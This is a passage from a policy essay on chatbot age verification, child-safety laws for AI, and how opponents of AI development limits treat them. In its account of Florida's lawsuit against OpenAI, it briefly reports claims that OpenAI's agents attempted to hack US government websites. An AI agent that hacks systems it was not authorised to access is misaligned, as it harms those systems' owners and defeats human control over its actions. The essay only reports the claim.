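1. **Declared age.** The user gives a date of birth when opening an account. This costs almost no privacy but relies on honesty.
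2. **Estimate from behavior.** Software looks at how long the account has existed, the times of day when someone uses it and the general topics they discuss. If it estimates that the user is under 18, the account moves to ChatGPT for Teens, even if the user declared an adult age.
3. **Face or identity document.** An adult whom the software has mistaken for a minor can take a live selfie or upload a government identity document. Another company, Persona, checks it. In Italy, Persona may ask for both.

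The estimate can change, so an adult who has used the full version for months may suddenly get the teenage version instead. Once Persona confirms someone's age, OpenAI stops estimating it for that account.

#### Wrongly classed users

The Decoder reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's behavior-based system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases, and that 100 million users a week were under 18. If both numbers are right, the system would have treated about 12 million minors as adults each week. The Next Web (2026) put the error rate at about 10%, but applied it to users in general. OpenAI may have improved the system since then.

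The other mistake is to treat an adult as a minor. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, including 100 minors and 900 adults. The table compares two settings of the same software. The 12% comes from The Decoder, and the other error rates are invented.

| Setting | Minors treated as adults | Minors treated as minors | Adults treated as minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 12% of minors and misjudges 5% of adults | 12 | 88 | 45 |
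| Misses 4% of minors and misjudges 15% of adults | 4 | 96 | 135 |

The stricter setting protects eight more minors but puts 90 more adults in the teenage version. More than half of the people in that version would then be adults. Because adults greatly outnumber minors, even a small error rate among adults affects many people.

When the software mistakes a minor for an adult, the potential harm depends on what the adult version allows. ChatGPT currently refuses erotic requests from everyone, so a 15-year-old in the adult version loses some protections but does not gain access to erotica. Under the plan OpenAI shelved, such mistakes could have given millions of minors that access.

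A selfie check can also misjudge age, particularly near the cutoff, since many 17-year-olds look 18. An identity document is more reliable, but some adults don't have one or would rather not show it to a chatbot company's contractor.

#### The privacy cost

OpenAI says that Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and that OpenAI itself receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. Users have to trust both companies to keep to this. Biometric Update, a trade publication, complained that OpenAI advertised the check as "fast" and "simple" without plainly calling it biometrics or facial recognition.

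People who avoid the selfie still give up some privacy, because the software keeps analyzing how they use the chatbot. Someone who wants neither the selfie nor the analysis can accept the teenage version only if the software happens to place them there. According to NYU Stern's *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*, the European Data Protection Board said in February 2025 that age assurance "must be the least intrusive possible". By that standard, a company should not demand a passport for a homework helper, but it could have good reason to ask for one before showing pornography.

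Age assurance also does little about fake images and abuse imagery. It could keep a 14-year-old from using an image tool to humiliate a classmate, but an adult who makes abuse imagery would pass the age check. To stop that adult, a developer has to prevent the tool from producing such material for anyone.

### How worried are the public, parents and teenagers?

In March 2026, alongside its record figures, the Internet Watch Foundation published a poll by the research company Savanta in which 82% of British adults thought the government must ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. Like many questions about AI rules, this one mentioned no drawback, so 82% probably overstates support for any particular law.

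Warnings about harm to children also did well in the Seismic Foundation's message test. The same paper, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, reports that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the 2023 pause letter, then rose in late August 2025 amid news of suicides linked to chatbots. It suggests that people judge how common a danger is by how easily an example comes to mind. The timing is consistent with this, but Reuters had also exposed Meta's chatbot rules that month, so news of the suicides may not be the only reason searches rose.

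Common Sense Media found that 67% of teenagers, including 71% of girls and 62% of boys, were at least somewhat worried that someone would depict them in AI sexual content without their consent. That includes mild worry, but many of the worried teenagers had acted on it: 38% had become more careful about what they posted, 30% had made their accounts private and 9% had deleted accounts.

Among teenagers who had seen AI sexual content, 82% thought it should be illegal to make such content about someone without their permission. But 23% thought it was less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt". The two views are compatible if those teenagers were thinking of invented people, though some may not realize how a fake image can harm a classmate.

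These surveys questioned children, so they show less about how worried parents are, but they suggest that many parents have not raised the subject. In March 2026, more than four in ten American children aged 9 to 17 reported that no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about AI safety, although 86% used AI (Common Sense Media (2026)). SSRS (2026), which conducted that survey, reported that schools had more often discussed when students may use AI than how to use it safely.

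Only 20% of the teenagers in the fall 2025 survey had discussed AI sexual content with a trusted adult. But 34% wanted to talk to an adult about it and did not know how to begin, which suggests that a preference for privacy is not the only reason so few had done so.

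## Why do opponents of limits on AI development often accept limits to protect children?

Someone can want companies to be free to build any AI they like and still want to keep pornography away from children, because a rule about who uses a chatbot need not restrict what anyone builds. Many politicians hold both views. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to stop states from regulating AI for up to ten years. He had also introduced the Take It Down Act, a law against fake sexual images, with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and President Trump signed it that year.

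Politicians also have practical reasons to combine the two views. Voters can picture the victims when children are harmed, and lawmakers can copy the remedies from older rules for films and websites. But opponents of AI regulation tend to accept child-protection rules only while they cost the industry little.

### The reasoning behind the distinction

An age limit on a companion chatbot restricts a product, so the developer can keep training better models and selling them to adults. In much the same way, a state can forbid shops to sell whiskey to 15-year-olds without limiting how much whiskey a distillery makes. A pause restricts development itself, so it would keep better models from everyone, including doctors and scientists.

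The philosophy behind free development has long included an exception for children. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. He excluded children from this rule because they need protection from their own actions as well as from other people. A follower of Mill could therefore let adults use an erotic chatbot but keep it from a 13-year-old.

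Limits on fake nude pictures do not need that exception, because the pictures harm someone other than the person who makes them. Permissionless innovation also allows restrictions once there is evidence of serious harm, as there is for these pictures.

Still, people who accept limits to protect children have agreed that governments may restrict AI to prevent harm, so they can no longer oppose a pause on the principle that the state should leave AI alone. They have to argue that the evidence of a coming catastrophe is too weak, or that the drawbacks of a pause would be too great. Both arguments are reasonable, but new evidence could undermine them.

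### Where the line blurs

Two questions help classify a rule: does it apply to a company that trains a model but never releases it, and does it limit how capable the model can be?

| Rule | Applies to an unreleased model? | Limits capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Age limit on a companion chatbot | No | No |
| Liability for a harmful design | Usually not | Only if fear of lawsuits holds the developer back |
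| Removing abuse imagery from training data | Yes | Very little |
| Pause on training larger models | Yes | Yes |

Rules about training data are hard to classify. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of images that developers had used to train image generators, included more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. A rule requiring developers to remove such images controls how they build a model, but it takes away almost nothing that legitimate users want. Even an accelerationist could accept the rule, since possessing the images is already a crime.

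A stricter rule would interfere more with legitimate uses. A model trained on legal pornography and ordinary family photos may be able to combine them into sexual images of children. To prevent this, a developer might have to remove all nudity or all children from the training data, which would make the model worse at illustrating a medical textbook or a picture book.

Testing a model for this ability is also difficult, because the test itself can produce illegal images. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved testers, including AI companies and child-safety charities, run such tests lawfully. Safety campaigners want similar checks for bioweapons and loss of control. Someone who welcomes the British proposal but opposes these checks accepts safety testing in principle and objects only to testing for those dangers.

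Liability laws don't ban anything in advance, but a company that expects expensive lawsuits may delay or abandon a model. The effect depends on what the company must prove. California's AB 1064, a 2025 bill, would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm or sexually explicit conversation. Few developers could safely promise this about a general-purpose chatbot, because it can say almost anything.

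Age limits are even harder to apply to open models, because their developers cannot check the age of people who run copies at home. If the law made developers liable for whatever a child did with a copy, their only safe choice might be not to publish the model. A rule that restricts ChatGPT as a product could then restrict the development of open models.

#### Florida's request

A Florida lawsuit seeks both kinds of limit. On September 28, 2026, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The lawsuit accuses the company of spurring young people to crime and violence (*Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, Law360).

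Much of the evidence in Florida's motion, including the Hugging Face attack and attempts by OpenAI's agents to hack US government websites, has little to do with children. The state also argues in the motion that OpenAI's leaders have publicly endorsed restraint and "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". In a video, Uthmeier told the company to "stop selling it to kids" and invited Sam Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*).

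Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that a federal judge had already returned the lawsuit to state court that month. Whatever the state court decides, the motion shows that a case about children can become a dispute over what a company may build.

### The Senate's 99–1 vote

The clearest test of child safety's political influence came in the summer of 2025. The House of Representatives had passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's budget bill. The Senate's milder version would only have kept states that regulated AI from using a new $500 million AI infrastructure fund, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

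Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the moratorium would undermine state laws on children's online safety and privacy. She and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut it to five years and let states still regulate matters such as child online safety, as long as they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

Blackburn soon withdrew her support. She said the compromise could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. She wanted Congress to first pass federal protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill about the harm online platforms do to minors. On July 1 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it.

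Common Sense Media (2025) welcomed the vote as the right thing "for kids, for families, and for our future". Child safety was one of Blackburn's main reasons for abandoning the deal, but opposition was already broad. Inside Privacy counted 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. The Markup (2025) reported that other Republican senators worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. Rand Paul wanted states to be free to experiment, according to Reason.

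Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, also had several reasons. She mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. She had earlier complained that the compromise "does nothing to protect kids or consumers", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

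The 99-to-1 vote exaggerates how many senators wanted states to regulate AI. Only Tillis voted against removing the moratorium, so Cruz himself must have voted to remove it. Its supporters had evidently given up once the compromise collapsed.

### Trump's order and the search for a trade

On December 11, 2025, Trump issued an executive order against "onerous" state AI laws. He told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override such laws, but not state laws on "child safety protections". The first draft of the order had no such exception, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The White House revised it after the draft leaked and members of Congress from both parties objected, so the exception may have been a concession.

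In the Federal Register's official text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the child safety exception covers only the proposed legislation. The order also created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and told officials to withhold some broadband funding from states with onerous ones, but neither part mentions children. Many summaries suggest a broader exception. For example, ZwillGen (2025), another law firm, described child safety as exempt from "federal preemption efforts".

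David Sacks promised that the administration would not push back on "kids safety" laws, according to Tech Policy Press. That promise may hold, but an official's remark gives a state less protection than a written exception would. The order did not itself cancel any state law, since that takes a court or Congress.

By June 2026 the White House was negotiating a trade with senators in which Congress would block state AI laws for three years and in return pass the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which deals with unauthorized digital copies of people. Blackburn, who had broken the 2025 deal, was leading work on the text, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). The trade was close to what she had asked for a year earlier, which suggests that she objected to blocking state laws before federal protections for children existed.

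A draft House bill that month also distinguished between development and products. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". A state could presumably still set an age limit for chatbots, but it is less clear whether it could require developers to remove abuse imagery from training data. The draft would still have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks.

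#### Votes in Congress

Congress has agreed more easily on child protection than on AI safety. The Senate approved the Take It Down Act without opposition, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, but it doesn't restrict building image models. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

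In June 2026 the House overwhelmingly approved a package of online child safety measures (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). On August 5 a Senate committee unanimously approved its own version of the Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). The committee advanced four child-safety proposals that day, covering AI chatbots among other things. The two chambers shared a goal but had not agreed on a law, and several senators had called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

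In September, by contrast, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The difference in Republican support is striking, even though it is easier to pass a bill in committee than in a fast-tracked vote of the whole Senate.

Some supporters of rules to protect children also support limits on AI development. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors, require age checks, and make it a crime to offer minors chatbots that solicit sexual conduct. A month earlier, the two senators had proposed mandatory federal testing of advanced AI.

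### California, Britain and the European Union

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, accepted some child-protection rules and rejected one he thought went too far. In October 2025 he signed SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide, and to take reasonable measures to keep the chatbots from showing sexually explicit images to users the companies know are minors. The California Governor's Office (2025) presented that month's laws as proof that the state could protect children and encourage innovation "at once".

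On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he feared it could effectively ban minors from using chatbots. Its supporters promised to try again (Contra Costa News, 2025). The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, then co-authored SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, with two others. It passed with bipartisan support (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *A Victory for Children*), and Newsom signed it in September 2026. The law requires crisis procedures, parental controls and outside child-safety audits, so companies know in advance much of what they have to do.

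The same package included a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, according to DanvilleSanRamon. Few politicians who oppose a pause on AI would object to the toy moratorium, because it would not delay medical discoveries.

Britain has also moved faster on sexual material than on advanced AI. Since July 2025, pornography sites have had to use effective age checks. In February 2025 the government announced plans to outlaw AI tools designed to make child abuse imagery, punishable by up to five years in prison, and in December it announced a ban on apps that make fake nudes. It had promised rules for developers of the most powerful AI models in July 2024, but had not introduced a bill to create them by the end of 2025.

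In March 2026 the European Union's governments and the European Parliament each backed a package that would ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent and delay some of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The EU already regulates AI development, since the AI Act sets duties for developers of the largest models. But even there, lawmakers who wanted lighter rules for industry were willing to add this ban.

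### Which explanation fits best?

No one seems to have surveyed opponents of development restrictions about why they accept child-protection rules. The laws they accepted and rejected are only indirect evidence of their reasons.

Visible harm probably explains why these laws reach a vote at all. Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, whose parents sued OpenAI after his suicide, while a future catastrophe has no victims yet to name a law after. Messages about children also did better than most others in the Seismic test. But visible victims are not enough to win over opponents of limits. Biased software also harms real people when it turns them down for a job or a loan, yet Trump's order singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" for criticism.

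A familiar remedy makes a law easier to write and defend. Legislators know how age limits for films and websites work, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a critic of the new rules, supports this explanation in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), where it complains that legislators are reusing their social media "playbook" for chatbots. But governments have also tested medicines for decades, and that has not persuaded opponents of regulation to accept safety tests for AI.

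The burden a rule places on AI companies best explains whether opponents accept it. The compromise between Cruz and Blackburn would have exempted child-safety laws only if they placed no undue burden on AI. Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed the bill that might have kept minors from using chatbots. The rules can still be burdensome, however, since OpenAI would lose a large audience by excluding minors everywhere.

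A politician may also accept a child-safety exception just to avoid voting against protections for children. The late change to Trump's order is equally consistent with this explanation and with sincere concern.

### Objections to child-safety rules

#### Free speech and privacy

Adults have a right to see and read much that is unsuitable for children, and age checks can make that harder. Free speech groups opposed the White House's proposed trade in June 2026. The Supreme Court's decision on the Texas law resolves part of their objection, but that law applies to sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. A general chatbot answers questions about contraception, homework and tax, so requiring identification to use one would burden far more lawful speech.

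A vague definition of harm makes the problem worse. A company that faces a fine for "harmful" conversations may refuse to discuss sexuality with anyone who might be 17. Similarly, the Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to act on a complaint, so they may remove a lawful picture instead of investigating.

To protect privacy, Ambrose recommends a "child flag". Congress would require phones and computers to let a parent mark an account as a child's. Apps and websites with age-restricted material would have to check for the flag and block that user. Adults would not have to show identification. The proposal comes from a think tank that opposes a ban on superhuman AI, yet it would impose a new legal duty on technology companies.

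The child flag would protect only children whose parents turn it on, and a teenager could get around it by borrowing a phone without the flag. But adults would give up much less privacy than with universal age checks, so the flag seems a sensible first step for limiting children's access to pornography.

#### Moral panic

Ambrose also argues that each new technology provokes a rush to protect children, and warns against moral panic about chatbots. By August 2026, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills. Some will surely be poorly written, and a company could struggle to follow dozens of different laws.

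Past panics of this kind are a reason to ask for evidence, but not to assume that the danger is imaginary. Ambrose accepts that child suicides and other recent events show a "clear need" for effective rules. She disagrees with legislators mainly about method. She favors parental controls and targeted safeguards, such as those for conversations about suicide, and opposes banning chatbots for all minors. She also praises, with reservations, the CHATBOT Act, a 2026 bill by Cruz and the Democrat Brian Schatz that would let parents set time limits and privacy settings.

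#### A way in for wider control

Opponents of regulation may fear, with some reason, that a child-safety law will be the first step toward controlling AI as a whole. Florida's motion extends beyond children to the development of new models, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* openly advises campaigners to use anger about everyday harms to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. The auditors that Adam's Law requires could later examine other dangers.

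But opponents of AI limits can also use child safety to their advantage. The White House proposed a trade in which protections for children would have helped secure a three-year block on state AI laws. Voters can guard against both tactics by asking what else a child-safety bill contains.

#### An excuse to avoid larger risks

People who fear a catastrophe can make the opposite complaint, that a government may pass an age limit, say it has dealt with AI, and leave the most dangerous systems unregulated. This complaint has some support, since Congress made more progress in 2026 on child safety than on advanced AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said the June House draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

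It is harder to show that the child-safety bills caused the lack of progress. Many Republicans opposed binding rules on advanced AI for other reasons, including competition with China, and would probably have done so anyway. California's legislature passed bills on both subjects. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws that set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, and the next day he signed 13 bills on children's online safety.

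Congress may also soon have to decide on both kinds of limits. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Democrats then won both chambers in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trump could still veto any new law, which Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees as a chance for light regulation. These conditions favor child-protection rules, which Trump has already accepted, over a limit on development, which he still opposes.
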